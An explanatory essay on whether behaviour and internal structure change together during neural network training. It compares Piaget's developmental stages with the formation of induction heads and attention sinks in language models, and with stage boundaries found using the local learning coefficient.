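# Do behavior and internal structure change together during neural network training?

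## What does it mean for changes to arrive together?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them, repeating this thousands or millions of times. Some researchers describe training as a series of stages, much as developmental psychologists once described childhood. One test of a stage is whether several things change at once when it begins, both in what the network can do and in how it works internally. The test depends on what "at once" means, which psychologists argued over for decades when studying children.

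### How a language model trains

Most of the evidence on networks concerns language models, which predict text. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how badly the model predicted. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions. The loss at a single position is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred.

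One training step takes a batch of text, computes the loss on it and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers measure training time in steps or in tokens processed, and they periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. All evidence about the middle of a training run comes either from quantities that the software logged during the run or from later tests on checkpoints.

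Most current language models are transformers, and attention heads are the parts of a transformer that matter most for questions of structure. At each token, a head assigns weights that add up to one to that token and the ones before it, then combines information from them, mostly from those with the largest weights. Many heads develop recognizable functions. One may always attend to the previous token. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it.

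In-context learning is improvement that comes entirely from the text in a model's prompt, with no change to its weights. A model predicts an unusual surname better after the name has appeared earlier in a long document, and a model given three English words with their French translations may translate a fourth.

### Two families of markers

To claim that something changed during training, a researcher needs a quantity to track across checkpoints, called a marker. Behavioral markers are computed from the model's outputs, such as the loss, accuracy on a grammar test, or the gain from a longer prompt. Structural markers are computed from its internals, such as the share of attention that a head gives to a particular earlier token. The learning coefficient, which measures how many ways the weights can vary without raising the loss, is also a structural marker, but it fits the category less cleanly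 because estimating it requires the loss.

Some markers change gradually, while others change much faster during a short stretch of training than before or after it. Researchers call this a phase change or phase transition. Changes in several markers are concurrent if they happen in the same stretch. The lag between two markers' changes is the amount of training that separates them.

Behavioral and structural measures need not change together. A head could reach its final attention pattern while later parts of the network do not yet use its output, so the loss would not change. Or the outputs could improve through many small adjustments, none of them visible in the one structural marker the researcher chose.

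### One structure, several dates

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided mental growth into four stages, and most of his research concerned the transition into the stage of concrete operations, at about age six or seven. His best-known test is for conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. The experimenter sets out two matching rows of chips, spreads one of them out and asks whether the rows still have the same number. Preschool children typically answer that the longer row has more, and Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, note that nobody seriously disputes that they answer this way.

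Piaget explained this by proposing that older children have reversible mental operations, which let them mentally undo the spreading of the row, and that these operations form an organized whole, a *structure d'ensemble*. The concrete operations stage also includes sorting things into classes, arranging sticks by length and working out what another person can see. On a strict reading, these abilities should appear together because they all depend on the same structure.

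In practice, children acquire the different kinds of conservation years apart. By Piaget's own figures, as Gelman and Baillargeon report them, children do not conserve number before six or seven, mass before eight or weight before ten. The gap remains even when the materials stay the same. Fischer and Bullock (1984), in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, describe the standard version with clay, in which a child looks at two lumps of different shape and says whether they contain the same amount of clay, then whether they weigh the same, then whether they would displace the same amount of water. Children learn to answer these questions correctly in that order.

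Piaget called this horizontal décalage. The term generally means that abilities thought to rest on the same mental structure or mechanism appear at different times. Lancaster University's dictionary entry *Décalage* translates the French word as "time lag" and uses number, mass and weight as its example.

Psychologists have often used the term more narrowly. In *A Longitudinal Study of Developmental Synchrony between Conceptual Identity, Seriation, and Transitivity*, Achenbach and Weisz (1975) used it only for cases where children apply a single concept to different properties at different ages. They did not think such cases hurt Piaget's theory much, since weight is harder to judge than number. They were troubled instead by cases where children apply several concepts to the *same* property at different ages. For example, a child may be able to put sticks in order of length but not infer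 that A is longer than C from A being longer than B and B longer than C. The difficulty of judging length cannot explain that gap. The general definition covers both cases, but the second is the one that counts against a shared structure.

These findings damaged Piaget's theory less than one might think, according to Gelman and Baillargeon. They point out that he never claimed abilities emerge strictly in parallel, and that his writings contain many predictions about which ability comes first. This defense reconciles the theory with the data, but it also makes the theory much harder to prove wrong, because the abilities in a stage may arrive years apart.

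### Brainerd's challenge

*The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (Brainerd, 1978) attacked the use of stages as explanations, and the journal printed replies from Brainerd's colleagues alongside it. One of them, Thomas Berndt, complained that Brainerd had left out the most common criticism, that children acquire the behaviors of a single stage at very different times. Berndt described two responses to this criticism. Some psychologists still treated simultaneous acquisition as the evidence to look for and asked for better tests. John Flavell, in a 1971 article on the stage-related properties of cognitive development, suggested instead that simultaneous acquisition was not crucial to the theory.

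Flavell's position makes most sense if abilities grow slowly, and Brainerd cites him among the reviewers who found growth smooth and gradual throughout a stage. An ability that takes three years to mature does not arrive on a single date. Two such abilities can develop side by side for two years even though they began a year apart. Berndt noted that if we give up simultaneous acquisition, we need something else to show that a stage is a general fact about the child's thinking, and he did not think anyone had said what that would be.

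Brainerd argued that a stage explains a behavior only if the theorist names a cause and can measure it separately from the behavior. A mother who is told that her son sucks his thumb because he is in the oral stage learns only that he sucks his thumb. Brainerd contrasted this with G. E. Coghill's work on salamander embryos, which pass through muscular contraction, bending, coiling, reversed bending and swimming. Coghill could tie those movements to events in the nervous system that he measured independently, so "it is in the flexure stage" helped explain why an embryo contracts at a light touch.

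Piaget proposed five criteria for whether his stages were real, and Brainerd thought only one would persuade a prudent investigator. If children acquired the behaviors of a stage in a burst, with little change before or after, there would be reason to suspect a common cause. He found no such bursts in the data. Children conserve number and length early, mass later and area very late, and some skills that Piaget assigned to concrete operations appear before or after that stage.

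Brainerd also warned that an order of acquisition may come from the tests. Multiplication is repeated addition, so any valid test of multiplying also tests adding, and children will pass the adding test first however their thinking develops. He called this a measurement sequence and applied it to the clay, where children must know how to work a pan balance to show that they conserve weight. Flavell, replying, doubted the example because he expected the same order to appear in children who were all competent with scales. Berndt pointed out that a child who memorized the multiplication tables might multiply before adding, so a measurement sequence always depends on an assumption about how the child does the task.

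Kurt Fischer's reply is the most relevant to concurrence. Brainerd wanted causes that come before their effects, but Fischer thought a theory of structures could also explain development. For him, the strongest test of such a theory was whether it could predict both the order in which abilities appear and which ones appear together. By that standard he judged Piaget's theory testable but largely wrong, because its predictions about order often failed and its predictions about abilities appearing together usually failed. Fischer's argument on method seems better to me, but they agreed on more than they disputed, since both wanted tests that a theory could fail.

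Mounoud, in *Similarities Between Developmental Sequences at Different Age Periods*, counted 44 commentaries on Brainerd's article about stages but felt that the debate had missed its subject, because Brainerd had judged stages only by Piaget's criteria. Researchers who study neural networks avoid part of this difficulty because they can measure a network's internals separately from its outputs, as Coghill did with embryos, and can repeat its training from the start. They still have to decide what "change together" means.

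### Three claims in one phrase

During a training run with a checkpoint every 100 steps, a behavioral marker might improve sharply and a structural marker might also shift sharply. Saying that the two change together could mean that they change at the same moment, within the same window, or in a fixed order with a short lag.

If behavior and internal structure change at the same moment, their curves start to bend between the same two checkpoints, even when the researcher saves a checkpoint every ten steps. A second run from different random starting weights may shift the change by a thousand steps, but it shifts both curves alike. A reproducible gap larger than the error in locating each change would refute the claim. Achenbach and Weisz applied roughly this standard to Piaget's theory. They gave 102 preschoolers simplified tests on color, number and length, twice, six months apart. For each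 property, they tested whether a child expected it to stay the same (for example, whether the child was surprised when a white toy car came back black), could arrange examples in order, and could make transitive inferences (if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C). Simultaneous success on all three tests within a property would have supported the strict reading of Piaget, but the study did not find this for any of the three properties.

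The same-window claim is looser, requiring only that both changes fall in one stretch of training, say between steps 2,000 and 4,000, in either order. It is informative only if the window is short relative to the whole run and the researcher fixes it without looking at the second marker. Two of the replies to Brainerd show what goes wrong otherwise. The biologist Herman Epstein reported spurts of human brain growth at three to ten months and at about two to four, six to eight, ten to thirteen and fourteen to seventeen years, and matched them to the onset of Piaget's stages. But the spurts cover about ten of the fifteen years between ages two and seventeen, so an ability that appeared at a random age in that range would fall inside one about two-thirds of the time. The anatomist Kathleen Gibson found that the cerebral cortex matured gradually, with no sudden change after infancy.

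To show that two markers change together in a window, a researcher also needs measurements from outside it. Fischer, in his reply to Brainerd, mentioned that his group had found a correlation of 0.88 between classification skill and shoe size among children aged two to seven. Any two things that grow with age will correlate, and so will any two markers that drift in one direction over training. The researcher therefore needs to see both markers speed up in the window and then slow down, and preferably some other markers that do neither.

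The choice of checkpoints also matters. Flavell (1982), in *On Cognitive Development*, suggested that a child's abilities may be more uniform at the beginning and end of an acquisition than in the middle. For two markers in a network, this is true almost by definition, because they agree before either has changed and after both have finished changing, however long the lag between them. Researchers can detect the lag only by using checkpoints from the period in between.

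Under the fixed-order claim, one marker changes first in every run, and the other follows after a lag that is short compared with the changes themselves. A lag of 500 steps is long if each change takes 200 steps, but hardly noticeable if each takes 5,000. Studies of children have found both fixed and varying orders. Achenbach and Weisz found that children recognized sameness before they could order, and could order before they could infer, for color, number and length alike. They had suggested in advance that a uniform order would point to earlier abilities as prerequisites or components of later ones. Gelman and Baillargeon cite a study that followed children over time, in which 13 grasped that a class includes its subclasses before they conserved amount, 12 did so afterwards and 13 at the same time. These results are inconsistent with a fixed order, but the two abilities might still develop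 within a shared window.

Even a perfectly regular order can be a measurement sequence in Brainerd's sense. A network that completes a repeated ten-token phrase without error has necessarily completed its first two tokens, so it can never pass a test of long copying before a test of short copying, and the order is not evidence about the mechanism. Structural markers help avoid this problem because they can be defined without reference to the behavior.

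In the original case of décalage, children grasp conservation of number three or four years before conservation of weight, so the two don't arrive at the same moment. The gap is consistent with a fixed order, though the lag is hardly short. It is consistent with a shared window only if that window is nearly as long as the whole stage of concrete operations.

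## What changed together when induction heads formed?

The best-known case of behavior and structure changing together in a language model comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported that during the same short period early in training, induction heads form and models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Knowing how an induction head works helps in judging this claim, because the mechanism explains why only some models can form one.

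### The two-head circuit

Suppose a model reads "plum chair river plum", with each word a single token, and has to predict the next word. The words are unrelated, so the only clue is that "chair" followed "plum" earlier. Two attention heads in different layers use that clue together.

One of the heads, a previous-token head in an earlier layer, attends from each position to the token just before it and adds information about that token to the current position. After this layer, the position of "chair" also carries some information about "plum", and the position of "river" also carries some about "chair".

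The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "plum", it compares the current word with the traces at all earlier positions. Only "chair" carries a trace of "plum", so most of the head's attention goes there. The head then copies "chair" to its output, which makes "chair" more likely as the next word. If the text continues with "chair", the same procedure makes "river" more likely after it, so the two heads can reproduce a repeated passage of any length.

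A transformer with one attention layer cannot form induction heads. A head computes the attention between two positions from the information stored at those positions, and before the first attention layer, no position contains information about the word before it. An earlier layer has to add that information before a later layer can use it. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a variant in which the earlier head finds where the current token last occurred and the later head attends to the position after that.

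Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the basic description on two-layer models and reported the results in a comment published with the paper. Scherlis replaced each head's real attention with an idealized version and compared the effect with disabling the head. Perfect previous-token attention preserved 99% of the earlier head's contribution. A simple matching rule preserved about 65% of the induction head's contribution, which rose to about 75% when the rule could also match two-token phrases.

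Researchers cannot easily identify this circuit from the weights of a large model, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English does not help. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's probability (copying). A head's prefix-matching score, a structural marker, is the average share of its attention that goes to that token.

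### One window in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, with one training run for each. The small ones have one to six layers, and some of them lack the MLP layers that process each position separately in an ordinary transformer. Six full-scale models have between 13 million and 13 billion weights. The rest are small models with a modified attention mechanism, their controls, and small models trained only on books.

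Their main behavioral marker is the token-loss difference, the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. (They call it the in-context learning score and subtract in the opposite order.) If the text between those positions didn't improve a model's predictions, the difference would be about zero.

In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens stayed below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Nats are the unit of loss when it is defined with the natural logarithm. At a difference of 0.15 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1.16 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, and at 0.4 nats, about 1.5 times as much. For the large models, the period of the rise takes up perhaps 1 to 2% of training.

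The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly in the same window. The loss curve also had a bump. A loss curve normally falls steeply at first and then flattens steadily, but here it steepened again for a while before flattening. Olsson and colleagues found no other place in training where this happened. They also noticed that the loss fell faster in large models than in small ones before the window, and faster in small models afterwards.

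The last marker is the path that a model's checkpoints trace on a two-dimensional plot as training proceeds. At every checkpoint, the researchers recorded the model's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce each checkpoint's 10,000 losses to two numbers. The path turned sharply in the window.

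One-layer models formed no induction heads, their token-loss difference never rose much, their loss curves had no bump, and their paths did not turn. We would expect this if the two-layer circuit were responsible for these changes, but Olsson and colleagues call the comparison weak evidence by itself, since one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways.

They also looked at individual predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the phrase "The Dursleys" occurs several times and takes up four tokens. The last of them, "leys", became much easier to predict during the window, as it should if the model can copy it from an earlier occurrence. The first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict because "Dursley" had come after "Mrs" both times before, and the model now gave more probability to the "D" of "Dursley".

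"Mrs Potter" is the more telling of the two examples. Many kinds of improvement would make a repeated name easier to predict, but the model also made the specific mistakes expected from a rule that copies whatever came next the last time the same word appeared. However, the example is a single paragraph of text and is presented as an illustration, not as systematic evidence.

### How many separate changes were there?

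The token-loss difference, the loss bump and the turn in the path all reflect one behavioral change, and the prefix-matching scores show one structural change in the same window. The first three markers are not independent evidence, because they all come from the model's predictions. If tokens late in a text suddenly become easier to predict, the average loss has to fall faster and the losses on individual tokens have to shift. The prefix-matching score does not depend on the model's predictions. Olsson and colleagues selected the window from the slope of the token-loss difference, so that marker was bound to fit it.

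That is still informative. The window was set without using the structural marker, it is short compared with the whole run, and the token-loss difference is flat after it. These conditions rule out the kind of correlation that any two steadily growing quantities would show.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how small a lag the study could detect. For the small models, Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints, one every 50 steps or about every 50 million tokens. They put the phase change in these models at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, somewhat earlier than their general range of 2.5 to 5 billion, so around 40 checkpoints cover it. For the full-scale models they saved only 14 or 15 checkpoints, each at twice the step count of the one before. One falls at 2.15 billion tokens and, for the models that kept the same number of tokens per step, the next two fall at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion,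 so only one is inside the general range. If induction heads formed in these models at 2.5 billion tokens and the behavior improved at 4 billion, the two changes would look simultaneous because no checkpoint falls between them. Olsson and colleagues say that co-occurrence is less surprising, and weaker evidence, with so few points in time.

The 34 models are also not independent trials. All models that trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, so an accident in that order could have affected them all. This is unlikely, because the models that trained only on books went through the same change. The researchers also concluded that the window did not coincide with a scheduled change in the training settings. This is not quite as clear for the small models. Their phase change starts at about 1 billion tokens, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment,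 was still increasing until 1.5 billion.

A harder problem is that induction heads and better in-context learning could both result from something else. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the window may be when a model first learns to combine layers, so that a head in one layer can use the output of a head in an earlier layer. Induction heads would then be one of several results of this ability, and other combinations of heads could account for part of the improvement. This explanation is more plausible for larger models, which have more heads to combine. Timing alone cannot rule it out. The researchers also modified the architecture and disabled individual heads to test causation more directly.

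"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives one more reason for caution. After the window, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens stays near 0.4 nats in every model, whether it has two layers or forty. But large models predict better than small ones at every position, and they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. As training continues, the loss at the 50th token keeps falling. The loss at the 500th token must fall by the same amount to keep the difference constant, and the remaining gains there are probably harder to find. So new mechanisms could form later without changing the difference. The paper therefore considers it better established that induction heads account for most in-context learning during the window than at the end of training.

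### Attention sinks formed later

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) presents induction heads as its case study of a phase change, but says that behavioral and internal transitions need not occur at the same time or be equally abrupt. It also cites Aoyama and Wilcox, who found that several kinds of specialized head formed in the same window. If attention were reorganizing generally during that window, the other common attention patterns should appear then too.

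In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tested this with one of the most common patterns, the attention sink. A sink is a head that gives a large share of its attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Xu studied three models with public checkpoints: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token (about 1 billion of 7 billion). By the end of training, 58% to 81% of the heads in these models were sinks.

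Xu tested each model at eight to ten checkpoints on sequences of random tokens with a repeated pair. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the correct token at least 50 times as strongly as a uniform baseline, and as a sink if it attended to the first token at least 30 times as strongly as that baseline. The table gives the first checkpoint, in tokens of training, at which each model reached each of three milestones.

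| Model | At least 3 induction heads | 10% of heads are sinks | 50% of heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion (first checkpoint) | 41 billion | 419 billion |

In OLMo, half the heads took 11.5 times as many training tokens to become sinks as the induction heads took to form. In OLMoE, the ratio was 21. Xu summarizes this as a gap of 10 to 20 times and concludes that sinks and induction heads form in separate transitions.

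The exact ratios are uncertain. OLMo reached three induction heads between its checkpoints at 10 and 23 billion tokens, and more than half its heads became sinks between 117 and 264 billion, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 26. OLMoE already had its induction heads at 20 billion tokens, its earliest published checkpoint. They may have formed much earlier, so the ratio could be larger than 21. But 42% of OLMoE's heads were already sinks at 104 billion tokens, so the ratio could also be as small as 5.

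The gap also depends on the milestones, because the one for sinks, half of all heads, is much larger than three induction heads. If the sink milestone is 10% of heads instead, the gap in OLMoE shrinks to a factor of two, and some of its heads were already sinks at the first checkpoint. In Pythia, induction heads and the first 10% of sinks both appear at the 6-billion-token checkpoint. Xu tested no checkpoints between 1 billion and 6 billion tokens, so the two could have formed at quite different times in that interval.

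OLMo is the most convincing case. Its share of sinks was still zero at 52 billion tokens, well after its induction heads had formed, and later jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighboring checkpoints. (Another passage in the paper dates OLMo's first sink to 10 billion tokens, which contradicts these counts.) So not all of OLMo's attention reorganized when its induction heads formed, and sinks can serve as a control.

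In Xu's checkpoints, structure also kept changing long after the window. The heads that passed the induction threshold when the circuit formed and those that passed it at the end of training overlapped by only about a third. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads at first attended to the correct token more than 150 times as strongly as the baseline. By the end of training, these ratios had fallen to 3 and 1, and other heads had joined the circuit. Xu concludes that the ability is stable while the heads that produce it change.

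The evidence that the ability stayed stable is less clear. When Xu disabled three induction heads in Pythia soon after they formed, accuracy on the random-token test dropped by about 10 points, so it must have been at least about 10% before. At the end of training, accuracy on this test was about 4 to 5%. Each model was also trained only once, so which heads fade or join may be due to chance.

### Why a few weights could move every marker

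With small artificial tasks, researchers can follow the weights themselves. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on strings of two or three symbols. A new random table for each string set the probability of each symbol given the one before it, so a model could not memorize the probabilities and had to estimate them from the string itself.

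A simple strategy is to count how often each symbol has occurred so far. A better one is to count only what came after earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Suppose there are two symbols, 1 and 2, and the current one is 2. If 1 followed five of the eight earlier 2s, the best estimate of the probability that 1 comes next is (5 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 0.6. The added numbers account for every table being equally likely at the outset. An induction head can carry out this strategy by attending to all the tokens that came after earlier occurrences of the current symbol, not just one.

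The transformers went through three stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. The loss then dropped quickly to the level of the simple strategy and stayed near that level for a long time. Then it suddenly dropped again, almost to the best possible value. During this second drop, the predictions shifted from those of the simple strategy towards those of the better one. By the end of training, the attention patterns were those of the two-head circuit. One-layer transformers never had the second drop, which matches what Olsson and colleagues saw in language models.

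The simple strategy seems to delay the better one. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on strings in which the overall counts carried no information, the models learned faster and had a much shorter plateau, even when tested on the original kind of string. The point in training at which behavior and structure change together therefore depends on the data as well as the circuit.

The first training steps of a simplified model, worked out by hand, show how the layers affect each other. The model has one set of weights for how far back the first layer looks and another for which symbols the second layer matches. The first step already moves the second layer towards the correct solution, matching each symbol with itself. But it gives the first layer almost no useful information and mostly favors looking at the current token. Looking back by exactly one token becomes the strongest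 option only in the next step, when the second layer is partly right. Full transformers showed signs of the same order, but less clearly.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, took this further. Their model reads a list of items with labels, then one of the items again, and has to give its label. After "brick 2, cloud 5, brick", the answer is 2. They used a simplified two-layer transformer whose weights all start at zero, and they proved that training can then move the weights in only 19 directions, however large the model is. In their experiments, just three of the 19 grew large, and each corresponds to one part of the circuit:

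- a previous-token weight in the first layer, which makes each label attend to the item before it;
- a matching weight in the second layer, which makes the repeated item attend to the label of its earlier occurrence;
- an output weight, which passes that label on as the prediction.

When they trained only these three and kept the other 16 at zero, the loss fell in almost the same way, and slightly earlier.

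The three weights always grow in the same order, starting with the output weight. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the list, including the right label, so passing that average on already helps a little. This step takes time proportional to N, the number of pairs in the list. The matching weight grows next, in time proportional to N². It takes longer because the untrained first layer spreads its attention evenly, which leaves each label with only a faint trace of its own item for the second layer to learn from. Once these two weights are in place, even a small increase in the previous-token weight lowers the loss a lot, so that weight grows quickly. Doubling the length of the list should make the whole circuit take about four times as long to appear.

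A rough calculation shows why such a system changes abruptly. Suppose the circuit's benefit were the product of the strengths of its three parts, each between 0 and 1. The gain from strengthening one part would then be the product of the other two strengths. With all three at 0.1, that gain is 0.01. With all three at 0.5, it is 0.25, or 25 times as large. Progress is therefore slow while every part is weak and speeds up as the parts get stronger.

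This can also explain how a structural and a behavioral marker jump together. The induction head attends to the right token only if the previous-token head has left information there. Edelman and colleagues point out that the second layer's weights may already be close to their final values while its attention pattern still looks completely different from its final form, because the first layer's weights have not yet changed. When the first layer's weights change, the second layer's attention pattern and the loss change with them. A researcher tracking the induction head would therefore find that its attention changed together with behavior but its weights changed earlier.

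These results come from small models under strong assumptions. The proof about the order of the three weights assumes that they all start at zero, that no other weights change, and that the question is always about the last pair in the list. A language model starts from random weights and has many heads that can learn the same function. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads gradually became more induction-like, and their combined effect produced the sharp change in behavior. In the language models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the scores of individual heads rose abruptly, but only the small models have enough checkpoints to show the shape of that rise.

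## Does the learning coefficient shift at the same moments?

Researchers can use a prefix-matching score only if they already know what an induction head is. To notice changes that nobody has described yet, they need a structural marker that doesn't require a theory of the mechanism. The leading candidate is the learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can vary. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions.

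### The volume of good weights

Suppose a network's weights are at a minimum of the loss, so that no small adjustment lowers it. Now collect all the nearby weight settings whose loss is at most a small amount ε above that minimum. They fill a region, and the region shrinks as ε does. The learning coefficient, λ, is the rate of shrinking: the volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ. (Some networks need an extra logarithmic factor.)

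For example, if a model has one weight w and its loss is w², the weights with a loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε. That interval has width 2ε^(1/2), so the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has width 2ε^(1/4) and the coefficient is 1/4. Reducing ε from 0.0001 to 0.000001 makes the first interval ten times narrower, from 0.02 to 0.002, but the second only about three times narrower, from 0.2 to 0.06.

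Scaling the loss by a constant doesn't change the coefficient. A loss of 100w² rises faster than w², but its interval shrinks at the same rate, so the coefficient is still 1/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes 0. When weights affect the loss separately, their contributions add up. A network with d weights has a coefficient of at most d/2. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, suggest treating the estimate as an effective parameter count that accounts for how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss much.

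### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed a way to estimate the coefficient by sampling. The algorithm starts from a checkpoint's weights and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss, a random move and a pull back towards the checkpoint. In the long run, it visits a weight setting w with probability proportional to

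exp(−nβ × loss(w) − (γ/2) × ‖w − w*‖²)

Here w* stands for the checkpoint's weights, n for the number of data points and γ for the strength of the pull. The factor β, called the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the algorithm prefers a low loss to wandering. The estimate compares the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the checkpoint)

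If many nearby settings have a low loss, the samples mostly land on them, so the average loss barely rises and the estimate is low. The method gives the correct values for the one-weight examples. Without the pull, the average loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4. The result is called the local learning coefficient (LLC) because it describes the neighborhood of one checkpoint.

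The method has less theoretical support in a real network, because the learning coefficient is defined at a minimum of the loss and a checkpoint from the middle of training is almost never at one. The sampler might find better weights nearby, which would make the estimate meaningless. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, got stable estimates throughout training once the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough, but they consider it an open problem why the method works there. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, suggest as a partial answer that a checkpoint may be near a minimum of a different loss, one that counts only the patterns the model has learned so far.

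The estimate also depends on nβ, although in theory nβ should cancel out. Researchers therefore keep the settings fixed across a training run and rely more on the curve's shape than on its absolute height.

### Why Bayesian theory predicts jumps

Bayesian inference does not settle on one set of weights. It gives every possible setting a probability and updates all the probabilities as data arrive. Watanabe worked out how much of the total probability ends up around a particular solution after n examples. The answer depends on a quantity called the free energy, which is approximately

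n × loss + λ × log n

The solution with the lowest free energy gets nearly all the probability. The first term of the free energy penalizes a poor fit and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second penalizes solutions that need precisely set weights and grows much more slowly.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.05 and a coefficient of 20. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 169 and 188, so the simple solution is favored. With 2,000 examples, they are about 276 and 252, so the complex one is favored. The free energies are equal near 1,460 examples. The switch is abrupt because probability falls exponentially with free energy. If nothing else distinguishes the solutions, the simple one is about 11 times as probable as the complex one at 1,400 examples, and the complex one is more than 6 times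 as probable at 1,500. The loss and the coefficient change together, which is why a jump in the LLC might mark the start of a new stage.

This argument does not directly apply to ordinary training, which adjusts a single set of weights in small steps. Bayesian probability can shift to a distant solution as soon as the data favor it, but a network has to reach it through those steps and may get stuck on the way. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), which proposes a theory of how fast circuits form, states the objection as "a free energy is not a rate". Also, n in the formula counts examples, not training steps.

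Hoogland and colleagues cite some evidence for the analogy from experiments on very small autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input. Both Bayesian inference and ordinary training jumped between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated LLC jumped too. For transformers, the Bayesian account is a reason to look at the LLC, but experiments have to show whether its changes match changes in anything else.

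### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights and no MLP layers, the kind of model in which Olsson and colleagues had studied induction heads. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens, saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, and used every tenth checkpoint for most of the analysis.

They estimated the LLC at these checkpoints, smoothed the curve slightly and placed a stage boundary wherever it went flat. A flat point could be a peak, a trough or a pause during a rise. They calculated the slope against the logarithm of training time because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. This divided the run into five stages, LM1 to LM5. They then looked for changes in behavior and structure within each stage.

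| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | The model learned bigrams, that is, which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | It began to use the positions of tokens and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and the token-loss difference rose |
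| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

At about 100,000 tokens per step, LM4 runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens. This fits the 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues reported for the phase change in their small models.

The stage boundaries are pauses in the LLC, so a change "coincides" with a stage if it falls anywhere between two pauses. Some stages are long, such as 5,600 steps in LM2 and 8,500 in LM4. Unlike Epstein's spurts of brain growth, the stages have no gaps between them and cover the whole run, so any change in the model must fall inside one. Finding induction heads in *some* stage is therefore no evidence that the LLC marks any change in the model.

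The better evidence is at the boundary between LM1 and LM2. The model's predictions were closest to plain bigram statistics at about that point, with a score only 0.3 nats above the best possible. To test whether the model used position, the researchers disabled the part that encodes where each token is. This made almost no difference to the loss until the same boundary, then began to raise it. Both changes in how the model predicts occurred near step 900, and neither was used to calculate the boundary.

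Later boundaries are less neat. The attention scores of the two previous-token heads rise through both LM3 and LM4, across the boundary at step 8,500. The scores of the two induction heads rise during LM4, along with the token-loss difference, which is an example of the same-window claim. The window is shorter than a fifth of the run, and the researchers fixed its edges without using attention scores or in-context learning.

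Placing the boundaries still involves some judgment, because Hoogland and colleagues say they depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the slope is taken against steps or their logarithm, and how close to zero the slope must be. They also repeated the training four more times with different starting weights and batch orders. Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs, while LM5 split in two in three of the runs. This is good evidence that the LLC curve has a reproducible shape, but weaker evidence that it matches changes in structure, because the detailed measurements of heads and predictions come from one run.

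Barez and colleagues also note that researchers have so far matched LLC transitions to known events only after training had finished, and have not yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

### Heads that connect before they work

In LM2, the heads that would eventually form the induction circuit began to compose, meaning that heads in the later layer read from the directions in the model's internal vectors that heads in the earlier layer write to. Hoogland and colleagues measured this with a composition score, which multiplies the weight matrices of two heads and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. The score is calculated without running the model on any text, so it can rise before the heads do anything useful.

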